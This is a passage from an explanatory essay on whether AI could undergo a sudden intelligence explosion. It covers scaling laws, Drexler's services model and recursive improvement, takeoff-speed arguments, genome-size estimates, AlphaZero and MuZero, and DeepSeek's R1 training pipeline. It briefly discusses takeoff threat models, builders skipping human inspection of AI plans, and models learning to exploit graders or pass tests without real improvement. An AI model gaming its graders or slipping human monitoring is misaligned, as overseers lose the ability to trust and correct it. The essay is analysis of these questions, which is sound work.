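- In speech recognition, entrants to a government-funded competition in the 1970s used knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. Statistical methods that did much more computation beat them, and neural networks later went further in the same direction.
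- In vision, researchers designed detectors for edges and other features by hand, until neural networks learned better ones.

In Sutton's view, a simple method can produce a very complicated mind. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and Lenat would have agreed. But Sutton draws the opposite conclusion from Lenat, that because the complexity is endless, people should build in only the methods that can find it, chiefly search and learning.

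All four of his examples come from fairly narrow tasks. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen (2020) discusses a broader one from the next year, OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, but was otherwise little changed. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text, mostly from the internet, yet it could translate, do some arithmetic and unscramble anagrams when given a few examples in its instructions. Nobody had built in a component for any of these tasks. Gwern took this as support for the scaling hypothesis, the idea that intelligence is little more than simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a sufficiently large scale.

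Gwern also offers an explanation of how predicting text could produce such abilities. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in about the space it needs for a general procedure for addition, so memorising is easier when there is little data. A huge collection of text contains far too many different sums to memorise, so at some point the general procedure predicts the text better and training favours it. He suggests that the same pressure, over many kinds of problem, can favour general procedures for learning new tasks. This account is speculative, but it shows why adding data might change what a model learns as well as how much.

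Gwern was right that further scaling would pay. He was wrong to doubt that GPT-3 would set off an arms race.

### What a scaling law states

A scaling law is a measured relationship between the resources used to train a model and how well it predicts. The usual measure of error, the loss, is higher when the model gives lower probabilities to the tokens (words or pieces of words) that actually come next. A model with a loss of 2 gives the actual next token a probability of about 13.5% (e^(−2)), as a geometric average.

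The curves that Gwern reproduces come from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When developers choose the size of the model sensibly for their budget, the law for computing power is approximately

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the amount of computation used in training and *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. So a loss of 2 falls to 1.78, and the average probability of the right token rises from 13.5% to about 17%. A thousand times as much takes it to about 24%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much computation, which is roughly a million.

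Under the law, improvement is predictable over many orders of magnitude, so a company can estimate how much better a larger model will be before paying for it. But each further improvement of the same proportion takes ten times the resources of the last. Later versions of the law also include a minimum error, since nobody could predict human writing perfectly.

The loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Standard language benchmarks revealed little of GPT-3's more surprising abilities, and Gwern admits that he cannot tell which abilities the next reduction in loss will bring. An individual skill may appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly.

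### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the system rather than disappeared. Vision networks at the time were mostly convolutional, meaning they applied the same small detector across the whole image. People chose that structure because an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and a network that had to learn this would need vastly more computation. People also collected and labelled the training images, designed a suitable network for most new problems, and were starting to design special chips to run the networks.

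Brooks thought neural networks still lacked some abilities that ought to be built in. One vision network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, but the network had not learned to work out an object's real colour from the pixels in a photograph. Brooks regarded a bigger training set with the right labels as just another way for people to put the knowledge in. He also complained about power use, observing that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts while a brain uses 20.

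Sutton's side has a good answer to some of this, which is that the parts that remained were far more general than the ones they replaced. The same convolutional structure works for all kinds of objects in photographs, whereas a rule about police and demonstrators covers only one kind of sentence. Even that structure was less necessary than Brooks supposed. By 2020, as Gwern describes, researchers were getting competitive results on images with the transformer design they used for text, provided the models and datasets were large enough. GPT-3 did not need labels either, because it learned by predicting the next word, which the text already contains.

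Brooks was right, however, that a simple learning rule is only part of the work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes how developers get the same ability from less computation through better algorithms or better data, and calls "algorithmic progress" a slightly misleading name for the combination. If part of the progress comes from choosing and improving data, people are still doing design work where Brooks expected them to. This is a problem for the view that scaling removes engineering altogether. It does not support a return to Lenat's programme, because choosing good text is very different from writing down what the text means.

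### Why scaling suggests a gradual takeoff

If ability comes from a simple method and a lot of computing power, the leading projects will be well funded and fairly easy to notice, not small teams working in secret. Each new model will improve on one that already exists, and rivals with similar budgets can train something similar.

Paul Christiano made the general argument in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), before GPT-3. He reasoned that many people will be trying to build powerful AI, and that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make. He concluded that before an AI can transform the world, a slightly slower, more expensive or less reliable one will already have changed it considerably. He defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff, by this definition, would include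 growth of about 19% a year.

Christiano also argued that the comparison with chimpanzees exaggerates how large a jump to expect in AI. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it did not favor the abilities that later made humans powerful. AI developers pursue useful abilities directly, and will probably exploit easy improvements as they find them.

The history of technology gives this some support. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that large jumps in an existing trend seem quite rare, with around five cases verified at the time of writing. Byrnes accepts that they are rare, especially where a lot of money can be made, but points to wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin as simple ideas that people could have had much earlier. These examples show that an industry can overlook something obvious, but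 they involve far less effort than AI research, where thousands of well-paid people are looking for new ideas.

The best test of whether clever ideas can substitute for money is how much computation past ideas have saved. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a wide 90% interval of two to 22 months. On its face, this trend favours small teams, since work that needs a data centre this year might need only a modest cluster a few years later.

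But the savings appear to depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient over the same period. They trained small models with and without the key innovations, which accounted for less than a factor of ten of this gain. Other innovations in the literature accounted for less than another factor of ten. They traced most of the remaining gap to improvements that matter more as models get larger, especially the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers. An improvement of this kind might save half the computation in a small training run and nine tenths of it in a large one. The finding rests on extrapolating from small experiments to the largest models, so the exact shares are uncertain.

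This result doesn't fully fit any side's view. Hanson expected progress to consist of many small gains, but one idea, the transformer, seems to have contributed a very large share. Yudkowsky expected a great idea to give whoever had it a lasting lead, but Google published the transformer and OpenAI used it to build GPT-3. A small team could have had the same idea and seen little benefit, because its computers would have been too small to show how well the idea worked.

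DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developers had limited access to the best chips, is a similar case. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, its final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million on more powerful chips for one of Meta's Llama models. That is an impressive reduction, but it still amounts to more than 300 years of computing on a single chip. The innovations that helped most were again ones that work best at scale.

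In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes attributes the long series of efficiency gains, so far as it is real, to language models' reliance on data and computation, which he says a brain-like AI would not share. The objection is fair, since measurements of one family of algorithms cannot rule out a very different one. But it leaves the cortex as almost the only evidence for a breakthrough that needs few resources, while everything people have built is evidence that breakthroughs need many.

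The success of scaling is therefore strong evidence against writing knowledge into AI systems by hand, and moderate evidence against the prospect of a small team suddenly overtaking everyone else. It is much less informative about a rapid takeoff among companies that already have the computers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that such ideas could support arguments for or against a software-driven intelligence explosion, depending on one's other assumptions.

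## The view that improvement comes from a whole research system

A company that trains large models uses many programs to do it, from ones that clean the data to ones that compare training runs, and some of these programs are themselves AI. Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that using AI in development this way was the most direct route to an intelligence explosion. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he accepts Good's idea that machines could take over the design of better machines, but he expects the improvement to come from the whole system of research and development, without any program in it having to rewrite itself.

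### Services

Drexler calls his model Comprehensive AI Services. In his summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) defines a service as an AI system that completes one limited job within fixed limits on time and resources. Drexler's standard example is translation. A superhuman translation system might contain more knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering than any human translator has, because texts mention all of these subjects, but it would still take in one text, output another and stop.

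The model is "comprehensive" because its services include developing new ones. If nobody has a system for reading a certain kind of medical scan, a development service trains one or combines existing services. Together, the services can then take on any task, which Drexler counts as general intelligence even though no single service can do them all.

He contrasts this with what he calls an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent, a single system that pursues goals in the world and keeps changing itself to pursue them better. That was the usual picture of superintelligence when he wrote, and he thinks it leans too heavily on a comparison with people. Learning and working seem inseparable in people because they use the same brain for both, but an expert who could no longer form new memories might still solve very hard problems. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system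 and then releasing a fixed copy. A central process can use the experience of many copies to build the next version, so a fleet of self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles a day without any car modifying itself.

Drexler's argument that AI will automate its own development has three steps:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, piece by piece.
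2. The parts of AI R&D that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI R&D.

The argument depends almost entirely on its first step, which anyone who doubts that AI can do original research will reject. It also does not predict timing, and Drexler deliberately assumes nothing about which research tasks AI will take over first or how quickly.

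### One cycle of improvement

The examples available to Drexler in 2019 were modest. Programs could already search for better network designs, training settings and rules for adjusting a network's weights, but people had to define the range of options. He expected new search spaces and fundamental ideas to depend on human insight for some time. His later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* adds more examples, and an invented case can show how they fit together into one full cycle.

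Suppose a researcher suspects that a coding model would learn faster if training adjusted its weights by a slightly different rule.

1. The company's current coding model writes the new rule into the training code. Other software works out how each weight affects the error. Researchers once derived those formulas by hand for every family of models, until tools such as Theano automated the job.
2. The rule has three settings with ten plausible values each, which makes 1,000 combinations. A search program tries all of them for 1% of a full training run, gives the best 100 a run of 10%, and trains the best ten in full. This costs as much as 30 full runs instead of 1,000.
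3. Another tool writes faster low-level code for the chips, so each run takes less time.
4. Tracking software compares the winner with the old rule on programming tasks that neither model has seen. If the new rule does better, the company adopts it.
5. The company trains its next coding model with the new rule. That model makes fewer mistakes, and it writes the code for the next proposal, which might be a better search program.

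No system in this cycle has modified itself. The old coding model is unchanged, and the company could delete it. Yet the next improvement is now easier to make, which is all that a recursive loop requires. Drexler calls this process "recursive improvement" and reserves "self-improvement" for a single system that changes itself. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, lists among the insights of his recent work that recursive improvement looks much more inevitable than self-improvement.

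Each gain may be small. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler accepts that removing one bottleneck changes little, but adds that removing all of them would be a revolution. Some gains don't come from AI. Theano, for example, was ordinary software, but it let far more people experiment with neural networks.

### Why many parts do not rule out an explosion

Drexler agrees with Hanson that broad competence comes from combining specialised parts, and that progress comes mostly from many small gains. Hanson used these points to argue against a sudden local takeoff, but Drexler considers them compatible with an intelligence explosion.

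The two are compatible because the number of parts matters much less than who has to improve them. A thousand parts are a serious obstacle if each one needs a team of human engineers, but if AI can do the engineering, it could work on them in parallel. Splitting up the work may even help, because it is easier to give AI a small part with a clear test than a vague instruction to improve the whole system.

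Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a larger system of tools and culture. Drexler can accept this, since he expects that larger system to accelerate. But he cites Chollet's essay as an example of the complacency that comes from assuming an intelligence explosion has to wait for a self-improving agent.

Drexler also doesn't have to choose between Lenat and Sutton. He assumes nothing about how any service works internally, so a simple learning method could produce all of them. His model also leaves open whether a takeoff would be local or broad. Research tools might improve across thousands of firms at once, or faster progress might concentrate ability in a few places. If one company owned an entire research system and that system outgrew everyone else's, the result would be foom, even if no program rewrote itself.

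### The role left to people

Drexler distinguishes between human participation, guidance and monitoring. Participation is work inside the research loop, such as writing the code for an experiment, and the loop may have to wait for it. Guidance means setting goals and judging results. Monitoring means watching what the system does, what resources it uses and what its products can do, so that people can step in if something looks dangerous. Drexler argues that people can guide and monitor from outside the loop. They could then do both without slowing research, and participate only where it helps.

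He limits this claim to basic technology, such as algorithms and training methods. Products that act on the outside world need much more human involvement. He doesn't regard that as a delay, because finding out what people want is part of making the product.

Guidance and participation are not always easy to separate. In the cycle above, a person could ask for the same score with less computation and leave a hundred experiments to run. But if one of the new models has learned to pass the tests without getting better at programming, somebody has to notice and write better tests. Further experiments achieve very little until then, so judging the results has become part of doing the research.

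Still, the model does not require full automation. If an improvement takes 100 hours of human work today and one hour after automation, the same staff could make 100 times as many improvements, provided they had enough ideas and computers. Drexler sees no obvious limit to progress per unit of human effort.

Drexler expects the feedback loops in AI research to tighten as AI takes over more of the tasks, and he allows for AI to take over all of them eventually. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, misreads him as describing a much slower future, in which AI services solve particular research problems but human researchers still have to apply the solutions and build something new. In Alexander's account, automating every part of AI research would be possible in theory but nobody's first choice. The mistake is easy to make because Drexler insists so often that no service needs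 to improve itself.

### Would one general system do better?

Shah accepted that services would come first, because structured approaches work sooner and with less computing power, but he doubted that they would last. He thought deep learning had shown that one system trained to do a whole task from input to output will beat a system assembled from separate pieces, if developers can train it. This had happened in vision and language, and he thought it was starting to happen in robotics. He therefore expected a single general agent to outperform a set of services at most tasks once someone could build one.

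Drexler replied by email that the single agent only seems simpler because its mechanism is hidden. His 2019 report illustrates the point with engineering design, which requires finding out what the client wants, translating that into specifications, and generating, simulating and scoring candidate designs. A general agent that designs aircraft has to do all of this too, even if the steps aren't visible from outside.

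That is true, but it doesn't fully answer Shah's objection. A trained network may contain as much structure as a set of services, but developers don't have to design it, which is the main attraction of Sutton's approach. The choice may also be less stark than either of them first suggested. One commenter described a language model that supports several other services, including translation and keyboard correction, each of which sends its errors back to improve the shared model. Shah broadly agreed, and thought the main drawback would be that the connections between services would be harder to understand.

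By 2023 language models had made the objection much more concrete. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Matthew Barnett (2023) complains that Drexler's report left the impression that companies would train a new model from scratch for every task. Companies instead train one large general model, called a foundation model, and adapt it cheaply to many jobs. Barnett illustrates the difference with invented numbers. If every task costs $1 trillion to automate, ten tasks cost $10 trillion, and companies will work through them slowly, starting with the most profitable. If the general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion. Companies would then go very quickly from automating almost nothing to almost anything.

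Barnett doesn't expect it to be quite that sudden, because each general model has been somewhat more general than the last. He guesses that going from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate nearly everything will take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation. At the low end, he would expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, though not one much like foom. He also expects only a few firms to make the best general models, because the fixed cost is so high.

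Drexler reconsidered the report in 2023. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models had shown that one technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He thought this significantly but not decisively weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complex than a set of services. In his defence, he noted that developers still fit general models to particular jobs with extra training and instructions, so a general model is a good starting point for making specialists. Developers were also using language models to write training data for other language models, which was consistent with his account of R&D, but research was not yet fully recursive.

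### Agents by choice or by assembly

A system that hands its plans to a person for approval will probably achieve less than one that carries them out itself. Alexander thought this would eventually push people to build agents, and admitted he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed.

Drexler argues that customers want results, such as a spacecraft design or a medical treatment. If a set of services can develop any new service on request, it can already deliver those results, and open-ended self-modification would add risk without any benefit. He accepts that competition will push people to hand decisions to AI where seconds matter, as in missile guidance and financial trading. For strategic decisions, he expects people to have time to choose among options that AI suggests. Even so, he thought someone would probably build AGI agents unless others actively stopped them, because so many people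 want it done.

Alexander also wondered how long anyone could keep thinking separate from acting. Research involves choosing which books to read, whose advice to seek and which part of a problem to work on first. A system that makes such choices well may outperform one that only answers the question it is given, and it already behaves a little like an agent. Today's coding agents support this doubt, since they decide for themselves which files to open and which tests to run.

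Wei Dai raised a simpler problem in the discussion under Shah's summary. He asked why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and then connect the combination to the internet. Shah answered that Drexler would probably not call the result an AGI agent, since nobody had trained the whole system to pursue one long-term goal, and people could still inspect the plans. But Dai was thinking of builders in a hurry, who would skip the inspection. Drexler concedes in his report that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

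Dai was mainly worried about safety. Drexler hoped that people would have superintelligent services for a while before the first superintelligent agents appeared, and could use that time to prepare defences. If services are easy to join into an agent, there may be no such period. The objection weakens Drexler's claim about speed much less, because an agent assembled from a set of services can do whatever those services can do for AI research.

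### How well the model fits today's systems

Drexler thinks developments have followed the logic of his model. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis written around the end of 2025, he observes that systems with several components now dominate, and that "agentic" products mostly organise work on particular tasks instead of pursuing goals of their own. He describes a division of labour in which competing models propose plans, people choose among the plans with advice from AI, and specialised systems carry out the parts. He wrote the essay in a similar way, with Claude identifying and summarising the core ideas of his series of articles while he steered the revisions and edited the result.

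His separation of development from use has held up well. Companies still generally train a model, release it with fixed weights and build its successor through a separate process. When Claude Code rewrites a customer's software, the model it runs on doesn't change. As he expected, the feedback loop also runs through a whole organisation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this is speeding up its work. It adds that no AI can yet design and develop its own successor without people.

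Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for that last stage. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) applies the term more loosely, to laboratories that are automating much of their research and engineering. It predicts that their effective workforces will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. So the term Drexler avoided is now a common name for something very close to his model.

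The idea of many narrow services has held up worst. In a typical coding agent, one general model interprets the request, plans the work, writes the code and often reviews it. The narrow parts are mostly existing tools such as compilers. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler allows for this by treating language models as general interfaces that understand requests and use other tools, and he maintains that it doesn't matter how general any single tool is. He is right as far as the claim about recursive improvement goes, because the cycle works equally well if one model fills five of the roles.

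Diversity among AI systems matters especially for safety. Drexler wanted diverse systems to compete with and criticise one another, but copies of one model may well overlook the same mistakes. Barnett adds that a problem in a foundation model might carry over to the many systems that developers build from it.

Progress is also less gradual when research tools share a model than when thousands of separate tools improve one at a time. When a company replaces the general model inside its research tools, its coding, data cleaning and experiment design can all improve in the same week, and all three contribute to the next model. Hanson's point that a better tool adds little to the whole fails for a shared model. It still applies to most other tools, and a new model does not by itself increase the number of chips available for experiments.

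## How much has to be built in: evidence from brains, game programs and language models

The human brain is the clearest example of a general intelligence, and the size of the genome limits how much of the brain's design people can inherit. If that limit is low, a capable AI may not need many built-in parts either.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair can take one of four forms, which is 2 bits of information, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, or about 16,000 for every bit of genome. The genome therefore can't contain a list of the brain's wiring. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so recording where every synapse leads would take about 450 terabytes.

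Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that most of the information in a working brain comes from the world. Adults know that clowns carry balloons, for example, and it seems unlikely that anyone is born knowing this. People recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object and may know megabytes about each. Even one megabyte per kind would come to 30 gigabytes, about 40 times the genome's maximum of 775 megabytes. The genome probably provides well below that maximum for building the brain, since DNA is highly redundant and much of it has nothing to do with brains.

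These numbers fit Byrnes's view that the cortex is a nearly uniform learning algorithm, because the genome would have to describe the repeating unit only once. His view is also supported by experiments in which the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. If each area learns its function from its input, the genome mainly has to specify how the areas connect and when each should stop changing. In an online discussion, one supporter of the uniform view guessed, with very low confidence, that a few kilobytes would be enough for that.

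The neuroscientist Anthony Zador draws a different conclusion from the same arithmetic. A colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider can hunt without being taught, so a lot of useful behaviour must be present before much learning happens. The genome is too small to specify the wiring itself, so it must contain compressed rules for growing it, which Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. On his account, animals learn quickly because they are born with the right structure, and evolution has produced much of what AI developers leave to training. The ferret results are also consistent with this, since the rewired cortex was less orderly than a normal visual cortex.

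A small genome therefore does not prove that the brain is a simple learner. The genome's 775 megabytes are small only compared with a full list of the brain's connections. At 40 bytes a line, they equal about 19 million lines of code, which leaves plenty of room for specialised machinery. The difference between humans and chimpanzees is much smaller, perhaps 10 to 40 megabytes depending on how one counts, but this does not show that the DNA we share with them has nothing to do with general intelligence, as one commenter concluded. A chimpanzee can already see, remember and learn from experience, and an engineer starting from nothing would have to build those abilities too.

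The length of a description also depends on what reads it. Another commenter imagined a program that contains a whole film and displays a frame whenever someone enters its number. The list of numbers is short, but only because the film is in the program. Similarly, a genome does nothing without a living cell that contains the machinery to read it. Someone else guessed that aliens who wanted to grow a human would need a few hundred extra megabytes of explanation about that machinery. If so, the ceiling is too low by less than a factor of two, which hardly changes the comparison with synapses.

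The more serious gap in the argument is that a short design can take a long time to find, as Greenblatt pointed out about Byrnes's simple core. Evolution tested nervous systems in an enormous number of animals over more than 500 million years. The size of the genome limits the length of the successful design, but not the number of failures needed to find it.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Game programs allow a cleaner test because their developers listed what they had built in and then removed parts of it. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody had found good rules of thumb for Go, so AlphaGo first learned from a database of games. It used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and a search program looked ahead by playing out possible continuations.

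AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used no human games and no handcrafted descriptions of the board. It had a single network and learned entirely by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then introduced AlphaZero, a more general version that also plays chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). It learns as follows:

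1. For each position, the network produces a probability for every move, *p*, and a prediction of the result, *v*.
2. The search runs 800 simulations from that position, favouring moves that look good and that it has not yet tried much. This gives a better set of probabilities, *π*.
3. The program plays a move chosen with those probabilities, and continues until the game ends with a result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
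4. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*, plus a small penalty on large weights.

The first term is small when the network predicted the result well, and the second is small when its move probabilities match those from the search. The network thus learns to choose moves without searching that it previously needed a search to find, and the next search starts from better suggestions. This feedback loop is narrow because it improves the program's play but leaves the training method as people wrote it.

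AlphaGo Zero still had some help specific to Go, all of which AlphaZero dropped. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so the developers turned each training position into eight. They also tuned the search settings for the game, and a new version had to win 55% of its games against the best earlier version to replace it.

AlphaZero's opponent in chess was Stockfish, which had won a major computer chess championship in 2016. Stockfish had many human-designed parts, including measures of king safety and pawn structure, many rules for deciding which moves to ignore, and a carefully tuned book of openings. AlphaZero overtook it after four hours of training. In a match of 100 games, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

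AlphaZero, however, had the exact rules of each game built in, and its search used them to simulate each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced this simulator with a learned one. Its program, MuZero, turns the board into a set of numbers and learns to predict how a move will change them. The numbers only have to let it predict good moves, rewards and the eventual winner, not reconstruct the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and achieved the best average score of any program up to then on 57 Atari video games.

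| Program | What people no longer supplied | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Rules of thumb for judging positions | Human games, handcrafted features, the rules and symmetries of Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games, handcrafted features | The rules and symmetries of Go, search settings tuned for Go, the 55% test |
| AlphaZero | Symmetries, the 55% test, nearly all tuning for each game | The rules, a network shaped to the board, a limit on game length, exploration scaled to the usual number of legal moves |
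| MuZero | The rules inside the search | The format of boards and moves, a list of legal moves in the current position, software that ran the game and reported the result |

Some of the human knowledge that remained in MuZero is easy to overlook. Its developers gave it the last eight board positions in Go but the last 100 in chess, so that it could predict draws correctly. They had to know the rules of chess to think of this. And although MuZero had to discover the rules by playing, the software it played on enforced them perfectly, which nothing does for a robot or a research assistant.

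People also still supplied the search method, the type of network and the computers. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate games. A commenter on LessWrong calculated that AlphaZero had roughly 5,000 times Stockfish's processing power in their match. With that much extra power, Stockfish might have scored about 80% against its ordinary self, while AlphaZero had scored only 64%. The commenter therefore thought it was still just possible that neural networks were of no use in computer chess. Stockfish's developers have since disproved that by adding a neural network in 2020 and removing the handcrafted evaluation in 2023.

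Self-play also needed far more experience than a person gets. AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level after about 5 million games. Another commenter estimated that a serious player might play 44,000 in a lifetime. Other players objected that people learn more from analysing games and solving set problems than from playing many games. That is fair, but it means human players rely on knowledge from other people, which AlphaGo Zero did not use.

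### One more tool, or evidence for foom?

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that the result favoured his side. AlphaGo Zero did without centuries of human Go knowledge and was stronger than its predecessors. A single laboratory had built it with a simpler design than before, without the many specialised firms in Hanson's account. Go programs had also gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted this and would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

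He also anticipated the reply that Go is a closed world, where a program can generate all the experience it needs. He pointed out that people had the same rules and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. One commenter answered that you can't work out facts about China just by thinking. Everything about Go follows from its rules, but most of what a general AI knows will have to come from people.

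Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, Peter McCluskey, had moved towards Hanson's view because of Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. According to Henrich, three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of IQ-like tests, and beat them only at learning from others. McCluskey asked why, if humans have a better general design, it is so hard to see at that age. But human brains mature slowly, and a talent for learning from others could itself be the improvement in design.

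Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He accepted that architecture matters a lot within a simple tool, but he still thought broad competence takes complicated combinations of tools. So in his view, even the team that found the last simple tool would not outgrow the rest of the world.

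Several readers complained that Hanson was treating a surprising result as no evidence at all. He answered with an analogy to terrorism. A big attack is weak evidence that attacks are getting worse, but each quiet day is weak evidence that they are not, and the whole record may show no change. Hanson has the stronger argument about AlphaGo Zero, since one narrow program is little evidence of how complex a broad one must be. But the same reply could be used to dismiss evidence from any single program, so it matters that he also named evidence he would accept, which was the complexity of the strongest *broad* systems.

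Some commenters were more specific about what would change their minds. One, who found Hanson more convincing, would move strongly towards Yudkowsky if scientists agreed that the brain is simple and uniform, or if AI systems kept getting more capable for years without getting more complex. Another wanted to know whether slow human thinking takes up most of the time in important research, and whether differences in people's ability come mainly from how well they learn by trial and error or from how well they draw on culture. Someone else would count it as evidence against foom if serious work on networks that rewrite their own weights and structure produced no large improvement.

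Neuroscientists still disagree about the brain, but there is now much more evidence about AI. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much the same was true of GPT-2, whose very simple design had beaten many specialised programs, and of its larger successor, GPT-3. He later judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else. These results are close to the trend the first commenter asked for, at least if complexity means the complexity of the network.

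### Why code size is a poor measure

The code that defines a neural network is tiny compared with the network's trained weights. Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines can specify a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote nanoGPT, a program of about 600 lines that can train the smallest version of GPT-2. The code takes up around 25 kilobytes and the model's 124 million weights about 250 megabytes, 10,000 times as much. GPT-3 has a very similar design to GPT-2, but its weights take up 350 gigabytes, 14 million times as much as nanoGPT's code.

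The ratio grew 1,400-fold between these two models, which overstates how much more people left to learning. A programmer can change a network from ten layers to a hundred in a few seconds. Developers can also often shrink a trained network tenfold with little loss, so the number of weights overstates how much it has learned.

But the size of the code understates how much people built. Karpathy's program uses PyTorch, a library of over a million lines of code and a modern counterpart of Theano. Training something as large as GPT-3 also takes a lot of code to spread the work over thousands of chips. This is real engineering, but people use the same library for image models, language models and Go programs, and can reuse it for the next model.

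One participant in the discussion of genome and code size suggested that a better measure is how many hours of programming it takes to give an AI each new ability. If it takes many hours, many firms will build AI for different jobs and trade with one another, much as Hanson expects. If it takes very few, one good idea could produce a large advance. The same person pointed out that a system whose complexity is mostly learned could take off quickly or slowly. It might read 50 million books in a day, or it might run so slowly on the largest computers that learning takes years.

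### What people put into a training pipeline

Most of the hours people spend developing language models go into data, practice tasks and grading. Even in 2023, Google's report on its PaLM 2 model credited more people with work on data than on the network's architecture. Developers have to decide, for example, whether 5% or 15% of the training text should be computer code, and they do this largely by trial and error.

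DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model describes something like an AlphaGo Zero for reasoning. The company started with DeepSeek-V3, which had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It trained a version called R1-Zero on problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, without showing it any worked solutions. A simple program compared the model's mathematical answers with the correct ones, and a compiler and tests checked its code. On a difficult American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 71%. It had learned to write long chains of reasoning and to go back over its steps.

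People no longer had to supply the worked solutions, but they still supplied a great deal:

- the text from which the base model had learned, almost all of it by human authors
- the problems, with answers or tests that a program could check
- the rules for grading, including a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places

DeepSeek kept the graders simple because a model can learn to exploit a neural-network grader. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero produced results that were hard to read and mixed languages, so the company put some human guidance back. It began training the finished R1 on thousands of selected examples of readable reasoning, which human annotators had helped to tidy up. It later added about 800,000 training examples. Around 600,000 of these contained model-written reasoning that DeepSeek had filtered, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and answering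 factual questions.

Grading is harder when there is no correct answer. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had its model Kimi K2 (2025) grade its own answers to open-ended requests against lists of criteria, some written by people. Tasks that involve using software also need a practice environment. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that it had trained its V3.2 model on more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts, many of them generated with AI's help. The largest American companies publish much less about their pipelines, so it is hard to know how typical these figures are.

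A current pipeline therefore contains far more human design than 600 lines of code would suggest, but most of it differs from the parts Lenat and Hanson had in mind. A mathematics grader contains no knowledge of how to solve the problems, and one grader can check thousands of them. The amount of design per skill has fallen a lot, even though the total is large and may still be growing. Skills that are hard to check need the most new human work, and research requires many of them.

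### Scoring the 2008 debate

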